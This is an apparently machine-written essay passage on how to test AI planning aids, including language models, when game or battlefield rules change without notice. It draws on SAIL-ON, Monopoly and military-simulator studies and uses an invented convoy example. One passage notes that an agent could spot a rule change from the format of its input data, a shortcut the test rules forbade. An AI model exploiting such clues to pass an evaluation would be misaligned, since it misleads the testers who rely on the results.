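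Their first game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Under the original rules, each got 6 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator nothing. Kejriwal and colleagues selected 30 strategies from a public library of more than 200 and had every pair play 100 rounds. They then repeated the tournament with 20 different sets of payoffs.

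They used two measures. Let A(i, m) be the score of strategy *i* against strategy *m* under the original rules, where 0.5 means an even result and the two players' scores add up to 1. Let Aⱼ(i, m) be the same score after rule change *j*. With *n* strategies, the robustness of strategy *i* under that change is its average score against all the others:

r(i, j) = Σ_m Aⱼ(i, m) / (n − 1).

The global impact of the change is the average distance that the scores moved, whether up or down:

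Impact(j) = Σ_i Σ_m |Aⱼ(i, m) − A(i, m)| / (n(n − 1)).

Both sums leave out a strategy's score against itself. A strategy counts as robust if its average stays close to its original value across all 20 changes.

For 27 of the 30 strategies, the average under the new payoffs differed from the original score at the 99 per cent confidence level. One more differed at the 95 per cent level, and two showed no significant change. Some of these shifts were improvements. The test also treats the 20 changes as a random sample, but the researchers chose them, so a different list could have produced a different count.

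The strategies that always cooperate or always defect varied the most, with averages from about 0.35 to 0.65. Tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's previous move, hardly varied. It is exploited about as often as it exploits its opponent, so the two finish nearly level whatever the payoffs are. Its stable average probably has little to do with adapting to new payoffs, because it doesn't use them to choose its moves.

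Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect, as one would expect. When one player cooperates and the other defects, all seven high-impact changes gave the cooperator the higher payoff, reversing the original outcome. The changes that Kejriwal and colleagues class as moderate gave both players the same payoff in that situation, and the three with the least impact left the defector with the higher payoff. A tester who wants to disturb a planner should therefore look for a change that reverses which choice is better, since making the numbers larger may do nothing.

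The scoring hides some effects, however, because it only compares the two players with each other. Under one change, both players got 20,000 points if they chose differently and 60 if they chose the same. Every strategy scored exactly 0.5, and Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy no longer affected the payoff, but a pair that chose differently earned more than 300 times as much as a pair that matched. Judging a planning aid solely on whether Blue does better than Red would likewise miss changes that make a war far worse for both sides.

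The second game was two-player Texas hold'em poker. Each pair of the 10 strategies played 1,000 hands, and a player's score was their share of the cash at the end. The five rule changes were swapping the players' cards before they were shown, shuffling the ranking of hands, shuffling the ranking of individual cards, removing every card below a ten, and restricting bets. Swapping the players' cards had the largest global impact, at about 0.09, followed by restricting bets, at about 0.07, and the other three changes had smaller impacts.

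A player that acted at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues explain that new rules cannot easily mislead a strategy that follows no pattern. If a pair now beats a full house, a player who ignores the cards makes choices no worse than before. But they measure robustness by average score, so a player also rates higher for being good against these particular opponents. Six of the other nine strategies fold after the first three shared cards if an opponent bets everything, which a random player sometimes does. Even before any rule changed, one of the more elaborate strategies held about half the cash against most opponents but only 24 per cent against the random player.

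Steadiness is therefore a poor goal by itself. In the convoy example, splitting the convoys evenly is steadier than always going north, because its losses rise only from 20 to 40 in 100 when the drone arrives. But a planner that goes north at first and switches in time loses only 10 in 100 before the drone arrives and 30 after, fewer than the even split in both periods.

None of the strategies in these experiments could read the new rules, search ahead or learn. The results measure how much worse a strategy does when it continues unchanged under new rules, which is relevant to a frozen policy that nobody can update in time. They cannot show how a modern language model would respond, and Kejriwal and colleagues list language models among the systems researchers should test next.

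### Can a language model plan from a new rulebook?

A supporter of language-model planners could object that this problem affects only an older kind of AI. A learned policy has its rules built in, but a language model can process a new rulebook in seconds. If it can also plan under the new rules, the staff only need to keep its instructions up to date.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports tests in which models played disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. One version changed the symbols, and others described the game so differently that the models often failed to recognise it. The models played about as well as in the ordinary game, which suggests they were working from the rules they had been given instead of remembered positions. But the rules stayed the same in every version, so the experiment shows that models can cope with new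 wording but doesn't test how they cope with new rules.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the rules of many games in a formal logical language. Three of the models did well in most tests, although they made more mistakes as the number of moves grew. Some errors came from rules the model had made up.

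Changing the payoffs is a harder test because the familiar answer becomes wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this on 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earned more points whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting in the last round makes sense in the ordinary game because the opponent has no chance to retaliate, but in this version it only lost points.

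A bargaining game gave similar results. One player offers part of 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal normally leaves both with nothing, but Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the player who refused got 40 points. The right policy was then to refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models did this reliably, and it was the only one whose developers had trained it to reason at length. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People in the ordinary game typically reject offers below about a third of the total, so the model's cutoff matched theirs rather than the new payoff. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10. Bin Tareaf points out that these findings don't show how the best current models would perform.

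Older models also had trouble when rules changed mid-game. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) tested six of them on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players rewrite the rules by moving blocks of text. GPT-4o was among the better ones, while smaller models without extra training struggled to apply the changes.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongPuzzleBench*, come closest to measuring the gap between knowing a rule and planning with it. They had models play six puzzle games through an ordinary screen, without instructions, and asked them at intervals to state the rules. In some sessions they provided a card explaining the rules. With the card, the share of rules that GPT-5.6 Sol stated correctly rose from 43 to 88 per cent, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50 to 60 per cent. It left levels unsolved in seven of the 16 sessions where its last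 answers about the rules were all correct.

In one of the games, the player frees wooden boards by moving screws into empty holes, and a level becomes impossible once every hole is full. A model can follow the rule that a screw needs an empty hole and still fill the last one, because the rule covers a single move and avoiding the trap requires thinking several moves ahead. The newer GPT-6 Astra did much better. Without a card, it completed every set of puzzles in the collection except the hard levels of this game, which a human player solved.

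*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of the effect of an announcement on its own. The researchers gave seven language models ordinary tasks to do by typing commands into a computer, then changed something that a successful solution had relied on. For example, they made a folder read-only when the solution needed to write to it. On the largest set of tasks, average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent, and GPT-5.5's fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent. When the instructions mentioned the change but not how to handle it, the models recovered 59 to 82 per cent of the loss, with an average of 72 per cent.

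The size of the original drop partly reflects how Singh and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only changes that broke a known solution. They also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once after the change, which favours that model over the other six. The comparison between announced and unannounced changes is more reliable because both versions used the same altered tasks.

Current models can handle most rule changes that are announced, and they are likely to get better at it. If a good model is told that the northern route now loses half its convoys and the southern route three in ten, it should have no trouble recommending the south. Effects that appear later are harder to plan for. If the southern depot has fuel for only 40 convoys, a planner that sends everything south will do well for the first 40 and then have to stop. A test of whether a planner has understood a new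 rule should therefore run the plan to its end, because asking the planner to repeat the rule or checking only its first decision would miss this mistake.

### When nobody announces the change

When an enemy introduces a new weapon, the planner and its users are seldom told what it can do. One of them must work out from the results that something has changed.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes how an ideal player would do this. The player starts with some probability ν that a familiar rule has changed and revises it after each failure. The convoy example, again with invented figures, gives a simple version. A loss is five times as likely at a rate of 0.50 as at 0.10. After *k* losses in a row on the northern route, the probability that the drone has arrived is

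π(k) = 5ᵏν / (5ᵏν + 1 − ν).

If ν is 0.02, this probability, π, is 9 per cent after one loss, 34 per cent after two and 72 per cent after three. The expected loss rate in the north is 0.10 + 0.40π, which exceeds the southern rate of 0.30 when π is above one half. The ideal planner therefore switches to the south after the third loss in a row.

If ν is zero, π stays at zero after any number of losses. This is the case for a planner built for fixed rules, which cannot represent a change in the loss rate and so must treat every loss as bad luck. If ν is too high, the planner mistakes bad luck for a change. At ν = 0.20, it leaves the north after a single loss, even though one convoy in ten is lost there when nothing has changed. Statistical alarms involve the same trade-off between missing real changes and reacting to chance.

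Language models have no ν that a developer can set, but researchers can test how they behave when a rule changes without notice. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among four actions in invented business, medical and security settings. A hidden rule determined which action was best, and the models could run their own trials to discover it. Partway through, the rule changed so that one factor stopped mattering, another took its place, and the effect of a third reversed. On a scale where random choice scores zero and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9.

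Two of the models never did much better than chance. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change and recovered only in part, ending between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level. A model's descriptions of the rule before and after the change were identical in 36 per cent of the cases where Wang and colleagues could compare them.

The models were better at detecting that a new factor mattered than that an old factor's effect had reversed. They detected the first kind of change but missed the second in 17.7 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 4.1 per cent. Red's drone is closer to the second kind, because the north still matters to the plan but has changed from the safe choice to the dangerous one.

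Much of the difficulty was in learning the rule at all. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule change, the average score rose by only 6.2 points, and GPT-6 Sol's score barely moved. Making the models run more trials lowered their average score slightly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran more trials than any other model, and repeated the most old ones after the change, but came third. Which trials a model chooses and what it concludes from them seem to matter more than how many it runs.

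Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in what models do after they notice a change. They used another AI model to label each step the models took. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised that something had changed in about 80 per cent of the altered tasks. GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5 per cent, but Grok did so in only 47.1 per cent. The weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. A planner that reports unexpected losses and then recommends the north again would be making the same mistake, so staff should not take the report as proof that the plan has changed.

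Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, seem to point the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol held an early record of 7.8 per cent until Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In November 2026, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the test, showed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Several smaller models released that autumn scored below 6 per cent. The best models can clearly work out unfamiliar rules, and Wang and colleagues did not test any of these three high scorers.

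But a player who starts without instructions knows there are rules to discover. Blue's planner already has a figure for the north, and nothing prompts it to check that figure until losses mount. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a top model could work out the new situation once it started investigating, but weaker evidence that it would start in time.

A model's performance also depends heavily on what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the system preserved its earlier reasoning. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, the software deleted each finished case from the model's view and left only the score. Most models did better when the cases remained visible. A headquarters that opens a new session with its planner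 every morning may be deleting the same kind of evidence, and a planner that cannot see that a convoy was lost on each of the previous four days could mistake a fifth loss for bad luck.

Developers can also design a planner for rules that change. The system in *EvoBelief* (2026) records the rules it has learned, uses them to make predictions and discards a rule when the results contradict it. In one test, it had to open a locked door in a small simulated world, and the key that fitted the door changed without notice after 20 of 40 attempts. The system dropped its old rule, tried other keys and returned to its earlier success rate. Detecting a change would be harder with convoys. The right key always opens the door, so one failure is strong evidence that the rule has changed, but even a safe route occasionally loses a convoy, so one loss is weaker evidence.

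Training on altered tasks helps too. Singh and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on unchanged tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, success on altered tasks reached 29.5 per cent, and the model also did slightly better on unchanged tasks. But the same software produced the alterations for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to handle the kinds of change that this software tends to make.

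## How can testers introduce a rule change that developers have not prepared for?

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA's SAIL-ON research programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) aimed to build AI that could cope with unexpected changes, and to test it on changes its developers had not seen. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator imagines chess rules changing mid-game, so that the board grows, rooks move like bishops, or a player wins by capturing all the opponent's pawns. He wanted software that could recognise that the world had changed, work out how, adapt its actions and update its model of the world.

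### How SAIL-ON ran a trial

According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), researchers had often tested agents (programs that choose their own actions) that they had designed themselves, so the changes in the tests were not truly unexpected. DARPA's SAIL-ON program selected ten teams to build agents and six to test them, with a firewall between builders and testers. It also required each agent to work in several unrelated settings, such as Monopoly, Minecraft and the puzzle game *Angry Birds*, so tailoring an agent to the likely changes in one game would not be enough.

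In each trial, an adaptive agent that had already learned the normal version of a task worked through a series of ordinary problems. Partway through, the testers changed something without warning and kept the change until the trial ended. A baseline agent, which was among the best at the normal task but could not adapt, went through the same trial. Both agents usually did worse after the change, and the testers measured how far the adaptive agent recovered. They repeated the trial many times with the change at different points so that the result would not depend on one lucky run.

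Pinto, Renz and colleagues applied this method to Angry Birds in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, with 18 different changes and 50 trials of each. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones, and the agent had one attempt at each level. The testers reset the agent to its original state between trials so that it would not already have encountered the change. A language-model planner that keeps notes between sessions needs the same reset.

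Some agents did well without adapting because their methods did not depend on what had changed. Holder and colleagues call these agents robust. In the convoy example, whose figures are all invented, a planner that always used the southern route would be robust to Red's new drone in the north. It would deliver 70 convoys in 100 both before and after the drone arrived. Before the drone arrived, however, it would lose 20 more convoys in every 100 than a planner that used the northern route.

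### Eight types of novelty

SAIL-ON sorted changes into eight types. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a mission in which an AI-controlled fighter must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers.

| Type | What changes | Example from the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no goals of their own | A civilian town stands near the target |
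| Agents | The features of people or machines that have goals | The launchers' missiles fly further |
| Actions | What another agent can do | A launcher becomes mobile |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A launcher stands on more difficult ground |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | A faulty sensor sends the fighter false data |
| Environment | Conditions that affect everyone | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
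| Goals | What another agent is trying to do | A launcher's crew hunts the fighter instead of guarding the store |
| Events | Developments that no agent in the scenario caused | An enemy fighter appears mid-mission |

The list is useful as a checklist, because a tester who only alters missile ranges covers just one of its eight types of change. But Chadwick and colleagues left out two kinds of change that matter to a headquarters. They never changed the fighter's own goal, because they thought this would defeat the purpose of the experiment. A planner could therefore pass every test on the list and still fail when a unit is ordered to stop attacking and fall back. They also excluded changes that make a mission easier, so their tests would not reveal a planner that stays north after the southern route has become safer.

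SAIL-ON's testers usually made easy, medium and hard versions of each change. For missile range, Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing the new value from a bell curve centred on 50 km for easy, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard. With the spreads they propose, a medium range would be longer than a hard one about one time in ten. A longer range is also not always harder to deal with, since it does not affect an aircraft whose route stays well clear of the launcher.

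Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, suggested testing whether agents recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to how things interact. By the end of the programme, Holder and colleagues had found no clear way to measure a change's difficulty in advance, partly because the difficulty depends so much on the agent. Testers should therefore try each change on an ordinary planner before labelling it easy or hard.

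### Two reaction scores

SAIL-ON measured reactions with two main scores. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the adaptive agent's score after the change with the baseline's score before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) is the adaptive agent's share of the two agents' combined score after the change. If A is the adaptive agent's score and B is the baseline's, then

NRP = A(after) / B(before)

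PTI = A(after) / (A(after) + B(after)).

In the convoy example, the baseline always goes north, where 0.90 of convoys arrive before the drone appears and 0.50 arrive afterward. An adaptive planner that switches to the south route after the drone appears gets 0.70 of convoys through. Its NRP is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78, and its PTI is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.50) = 0.58. The table compares this with other cases.

| What changes | What the tested planner does | Share arriving | NRP | PTI |
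|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern losses rise to 0.50 | Moves south | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Northern losses rise to 0.50 | Stays north | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Northern losses rise to 0.50 | Splits convoys evenly, as it always has | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Northern losses rise to 0.25 | Stays north, which is still right | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Southern losses fall to 0.02 | Stays north, which is now wrong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
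| Southern losses fall to 0.02 | Moves south | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.52 |

NRP mixes the quality of the response with the severity of the change. A planner that responds perfectly to the drone scores 0.78, while one that misses the improvement in the south scores 1.00. PTI avoids this by comparing both agents under the new conditions, but a planner that stays north scores 0.50 whether staying is right or wrong. The even split scores 0.55, which looks like adaptation although the planner has changed nothing.

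Averages over the whole period after the change also hide how long a planner takes to adapt. If the adaptive planner sends 20 more convoys north before switching, its NRP over 100 convoys falls only from 0.78 to 0.73. SAIL-ON therefore calculated NRP for the first tenth of the problems after the change, and PTI for both the first and last tenths. This planner's NRP over the first tenth would be 0.56.

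Testers who wrote the change know the best achievable result, so they can add a simpler measure, the share of avoidable losses that the planner avoided. After the drone arrives, this share is 100 per cent for moving south, 50 per cent for the even split and zero for staying north. When the northern loss rate rises only to 0.25, there are no avoidable losses, and the tester should check that the planner did not switch unnecessarily.

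Pinto and colleagues found similar problems in practice. After one harmful change in Angry Birds, an agent had an NRP of 0.12 but earned 74 per cent of the combined score over the last ten levels, so it did much better than the baseline. Their NRP used an earlier formula, A(after) / (A(after) + B(before)), which would give the successful convoy planner 0.44 instead of 0.78. Anyone comparing published scores needs to check which formula the testers used.

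### Monopoly with hidden changes

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a Monopoly simulator that SAIL-ON's testers used. The testers kept a library of about 45 to 50 rule changes that they did not publish. An agent from an outside team plays a tournament against three players with fixed strategies, and its score is the share of games it wins. In a 40-game tournament, for example, the first nine games might follow the normal rules and the rest a changed version. When the change starts varies slightly between tournaments.

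Small changes to Monopoly can matter a great deal. A player must own every property of one colour before building on any of them, and Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two dark blue properties. If the tester makes Boardwalk lime green, its owner can build at once. If the tester makes both lime green, nothing important changes. If the tester adds a third die, a player on Park Place can no longer land on Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll. This makes owning both less profitable, while owning all four railroads remains valuable. A loaded die is harder to notice, because a player has to see many rolls before the pattern is clear.

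Testers also need a stopping rule, because a rule change can make a game go on forever. When Kejriwal and Thomas made every property in the simulator green except Boardwalk and Park Place, many games never ended. Two players would each own one of the blue properties and refuse to sell, so neither could build, and everyone kept collecting $200 on each trip around the board.

An agent's code may also crash when it receives a colour name it has never seen, which prevents the tester from measuring how well it plays. The testers therefore ran each agent before the formal test to check that it worked. Conversely, a planner may detect the change from the format of its data. If a tester adds a column called "drone" to the convoy records, the planner can react to the new column before losing any trucks. SAIL-ON's rules prohibited agents from using such clues, but Kejriwal and Thomas admit that this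 depended partly on good faith. A tester can avoid the problem by keeping the data format the same and changing only the losses.

### Tests in a military simulator

*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner called HYDRA in two military simulators, one more detailed than the other. HYDRA's aircraft had to destroy a radar station without being hit by surface-to-air missiles. Engineers wrote HYDRA's forward model by hand. After each battle, HYDRA compares the result with the model's prediction. If the difference is large, it tries small adjustments to the model, such as a longer missile range, until the model fits what happened, then uses the repaired model to plan the next battle. In the less detailed simulator, calculating a repair took 7 to 74 seconds on a Mac.

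The baseline was the same planner without detection or repair. Each campaign consisted of 20 battles, and the change began at a randomly chosen one. The table shows results from the more detailed simulator after three of the changes.

| Change | Target destroyed: baseline | Target destroyed: HYDRA | Aircraft survived: baseline | Aircraft survived: HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles fly further | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
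| Target is harder to destroy | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather on the route | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

A fourth change placed a protected site so close to the target that the right decision was to abort. The baseline hit the protected site in every battle after the change, while HYDRA hit it in 5 per cent. HYDRA also destroyed the target in only 5 per cent, so anyone who counted only destroyed targets would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

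PTI can be misleading when the baseline fails completely, as in the missile-range result. When the score is the share of targets destroyed, HYDRA's NRP is 0.09/1.00 = 0.09, but its PTI is 0.09/(0.09 + 0) = 1.00, the highest possible value.

The sample was also very small. The percentages in the table are consistent with a single 20-battle campaign for each change. For missile range, they fit nine battles before the change and 11 after it, so the 9 per cent would be one success in 11, which could easily be luck. The results for the harder target and the weather would be 9 successes in 14 and 12 in 17, too many to put down to chance. But all the battles in a campaign depend on the same few repairs, so a second campaign might have gone differently.

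Adaptation also made HYDRA less successful before anything changed. In the missile-range campaign, HYDRA raised a false alarm in 22 per cent of the earlier battles and destroyed the target in 78 per cent, while the baseline destroyed it every time. For the harder target, HYDRA's figures were 17 and 83 per cent. Each pair adds up to 100, which suggests that HYDRA failed the mission whenever it raised a false alarm. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not yet account for all the ordinary randomness in this simulator.

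After the missile range increased, HYDRA destroyed the target in every battle in the less detailed simulator, but in 9 per cent of battles in the detailed one. A good result in a simple simulator may therefore not carry over to a more detailed one, let alone to a war.

The engineers chose in advance which parts of its model HYDRA could repair: weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, missile ranges and the strength of enemy equipment. All four changes in the detailed simulator involved something on this list. The results show that HYDRA can find which of a few known settings has changed, but they are much weaker evidence that it can handle changes the engineers had not thought of. For example, HYDRA would have no setting to adjust if Red's drone crews started waiting for convoys at a bridge.

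### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Two of the changes in the less detailed simulator involved enemy aircraft, which were not on HYDRA's list. HYDRA often inferred that the enemy's missiles had a longer range, so it chose a wider route that happened to avoid the aircraft.

Holder and colleagues found something similar across SAIL-ON. How well an agent reacted did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change, and being able to describe the change did not help much either. Investigating a change also takes time away from the task, so an agent has to balance the two. Chadwick and colleagues overlooked the difference between understanding a change and responding well to it when they proposed scoring for the fighter mission. They gave 1 point for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for aborting safely and 0 for failure, and treated full marks as proof that the agent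 detected and understood the change. HYDRA could earn full marks with the wrong explanation, and a planner that aborted every mission would score 0.5 without noticing any change.

More recent results with language models seem to contradict this. Wang and colleagues tested models on tasks where a hidden rule changed partway through. The four models that made the best decisions were also the four best at identifying what had changed, in the same order. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64 per cent on identification, GPT-6 Sol 48, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45 and Qwen3.8-27B 26. The other four scored 14 or less. But a generally more capable model would probably do better at both tasks, so the ranking does not show that one ability caused the other. GPT-6 Luna scored 10 per cent on identification, far below Qwen3.8-27B, but its decisions were almost as good.

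A wrong explanation does little harm as long as it leads to the right action. A planner that attributes the northern losses to bad weather will also move south, but it may return north when the weather clears, even though the drone is still there. Testers should therefore continue a run long enough for a wrong explanation to lead to a wrong action, and score the planner's explanation separately from its choice of route.

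### Scoring the process of adapting

Ying and colleagues proposed in 2025 that testers use new games to score both how a system adapts and its final result. The testers would give the system a limited number of attempts and plot its success against the number used, or count how many it needed to match an average person. They would also record what it explored and ask it questions about the rules.

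Suppose two planners both switch to sending convoys south, one after four northern convoys and the other after 40. Their average scores over the last ten convoys of a 100-convoy run would be the same. But each convoy sent north after the drone arrives adds 0.20 to the expected losses, so the slower planner would lose about eight extra convoys and the faster one fewer than one. A record of their exploration would also show whether either planner proposed sending an empty truck down the other route first.

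Questioning a planner can alert it that something is about to happen. Wang and colleagues asked their models about the hidden rule just before it changed and again at the end, and they removed the first exchange from the model's context before continuing. A tester who questions a planning aid during a run should also remove the exchange before the run continues.

A game stops being new once people or AI systems have played it. Ying and colleagues therefore want a process that keeps producing games, for example by changing the rules, goals or number of players in existing ones. Language models could write many of them, and people would check that they make sense and that an ordinary player can learn them. The human players would also provide a baseline. For a planning aid, the baseline should be a staff that receives the same reports. Otherwise, a tester could not tell whether an aid that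 missed the drone for 20 convoys did worse than a competent staff would.

The questions about rules are the most debatable part of the proposal. Ying and colleagues concede that it is difficult to measure what a neural network has learned about its environment, and that some systems might adapt without any internal model. SAIL-ON's experience supports using the answers to help explain why a planner failed, but not in place of the planner's results.

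### Turning wargame practice into a test

The people who would play Red are the best ones to write the change, because their job is to find ways to defeat Blue. They should know the military problem but not the planner's code. An umpire can then check that each change could happen in a real conflict and decide its effects. Most of the changes should alter which choice is best, since earlier experiments with fixed strategies found that some large changes in payoffs had no effect. A few should leave the best choice unchanged, to catch planners that switch unnecessarily.

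Holder and colleagues point out that secrecy keeps outside reviewers from easily checking a result, because they do not know what the testers changed. One solution is to deposit the rule-change log with a third party before the first run and publish it after the last. The testers then need new changes for the next round, since developers will have seen the old ones.

Testers should run each change both announced and unannounced. If a planner moves south when its instructions include the new northern loss rate but stays north when they don't, its weakness is noticing the change. If it stays north in both runs, better monitoring won't help. Testers can also give partial notice, which is common in war. Chao and colleagues did this with the protected site, which HYDRA learned about from a news report after the battle.

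The timing of the change needs as much care as its content. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) tests recovery from a well-established belief by changing a rule only after the agent has succeeded with it a set number of times. However, an agent could learn to expect a change after that many successes, so Langley recommends random timing.

Even random timing is not enough if the planner knows a change will come. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know each trial contains exactly one change. A planner that expects a change needs fewer losses to abandon the north, so it will react sooner in a test than it would in ordinary use. Testers can address this by giving the change the same small chance of starting before every convoy. At 2 per cent, the change arrives after about 50 convoys on average, the planner cannot use the time elapsed to predict it, and about 13 per cent of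 100-convoy runs contain no change at all.

SAIL-ON's changes stayed in force, but an enemy would respond to what Blue did next. A planner that moves south permanently gets full marks in the fixed test. But if Red is free to respond and follows it south with the drone, the planner's PTI falls to 0.50, no better than the baseline's. Testers should run the fixed version first, because its result is easier to interpret, and then let Red exploit the change.

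Every test also needs a control run in which the rules stay the same. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule change from their test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points, while the weakest models gained less than one. The weak models had hardly learned the original rule, so changing it had little effect on their scores. Without the control, a tester might have blamed their low scores on the change.

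The control works best when it uses the same random draws as the run with the rule change. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of 20 games with hidden rules, has deterministic outcomes so that testers can replay a game and compare agents under identical conditions. In a simulator that involves chance, testers can achieve something similar by reusing the random numbers. For example, if convoy 12 draws 0.38, it is lost whenever the loss rate is above 0.38. It would get through in the north before the drone appears and be lost afterward, so the tester would know that the drone caused the loss.

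For a full comparison, testers run an adaptive planner and a frozen one, each with and without the rule change. The invented figures below show the share of convoys that arrive in each case.

| Planner | No change | Drone arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Here the adaptive planner saves 20 convoys in every 100 when the drone is present, but loses 2 in every 100 because of false alarms when the drone is absent. The adaptive planner is the better choice if the drone threatens more than about one convoy in 11.

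### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the frozen planner delivers a convoy with probability p₁ = 0.50 and the adaptive one with probability p₂ = 0.70. The tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, known as 80 per cent power, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. With p̄ as the average of the two probabilities, the number of runs needed for each planner is approximately

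n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

This gives about 93 runs per arm, or 186 in total. The runs must be independent, so each uses a fresh planner and records one convoy. Ninety-three convoys from one campaign would not be independent, because they all depend on whether that planner happened to notice the drone early.

Recording several convoys per run reduces the number of runs needed, but not in proportion to the number of convoys. If outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2, ten convoys from one run provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The tester would then need about 27 runs per arm instead of 93, but would have to record 270 convoys instead of 93.

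Small differences take far more runs to detect. The tester would need about 3,800 runs per arm to detect the drop from 0.90 to 0.88 that false alarms cause in the table.

### What to simulate and what to umpire

This many runs is practical only in simulation. Eight types of change at three levels of difficulty make 24 changes, and running each change 93 times with each of two planners takes 4,464 runs. At one minute per run, a single computer would finish in about three days. A headquarters that played one umpired game a day would need 186 working days to test a single change with both planners, and any inconsistency in the umpires' rulings would increase the number of games needed.

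Simulation is therefore well suited to measuring how often a planner recovers, how long it takes, how many false alarms it raises and how its performance varies with the severity of the change. These measurements all depend on mechanics that someone has already written into the simulator.

A few umpired games are better for finding changes that nobody has written down. Red can propose sending a courier or ambushing trucks at a bridge, and the umpire can rule on it even if the software has no such action. These games also show whether the staff can describe the new situation to the planner and understand its answer. Five games have a 97 per cent chance of revealing a problem that occurs in half of all games, but only a 41 per cent chance of revealing one that occurs in a tenth. Five games are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If a planner recovers in four of them, its true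 rate could be anywhere from about 30 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

The two methods work best when testers alternate between them. When Red finds a damaging move in an umpired game, programmers can add it to the simulator and run it hundreds of times with different settings. If a change defeats the planner in the simulator, Red and the umpires can play it through to judge whether a real enemy could make it.

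## Who scores a plan when the written rules no longer settle the outcome?

Suppose Red's drone crews in the invented convoy example start waiting at a bridge, and the planner responds by sending trucks across one at a time after dark. The simulator has no entry for this, so a person or an AI has to decide how many trucks get through. The score then depends on the judge as well as the planner. If the plan scores 60 one day and 70 the next, the judge may just have been more generous the second time. Downes-Martin's argument that the umpire is a game's dominant player therefore applies to software tests too.

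### The same moves under four methods

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the judge matters by having AI judges rule again on 378 player actions from nine games. The games concerned an investigation into AI agents that had broken into a company's servers, and every player followed a fixed script. Each action came with the player's stated chance of success and arguments for and against, which the judge turned into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the original die rolls, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did.

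In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling without the rulebook, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

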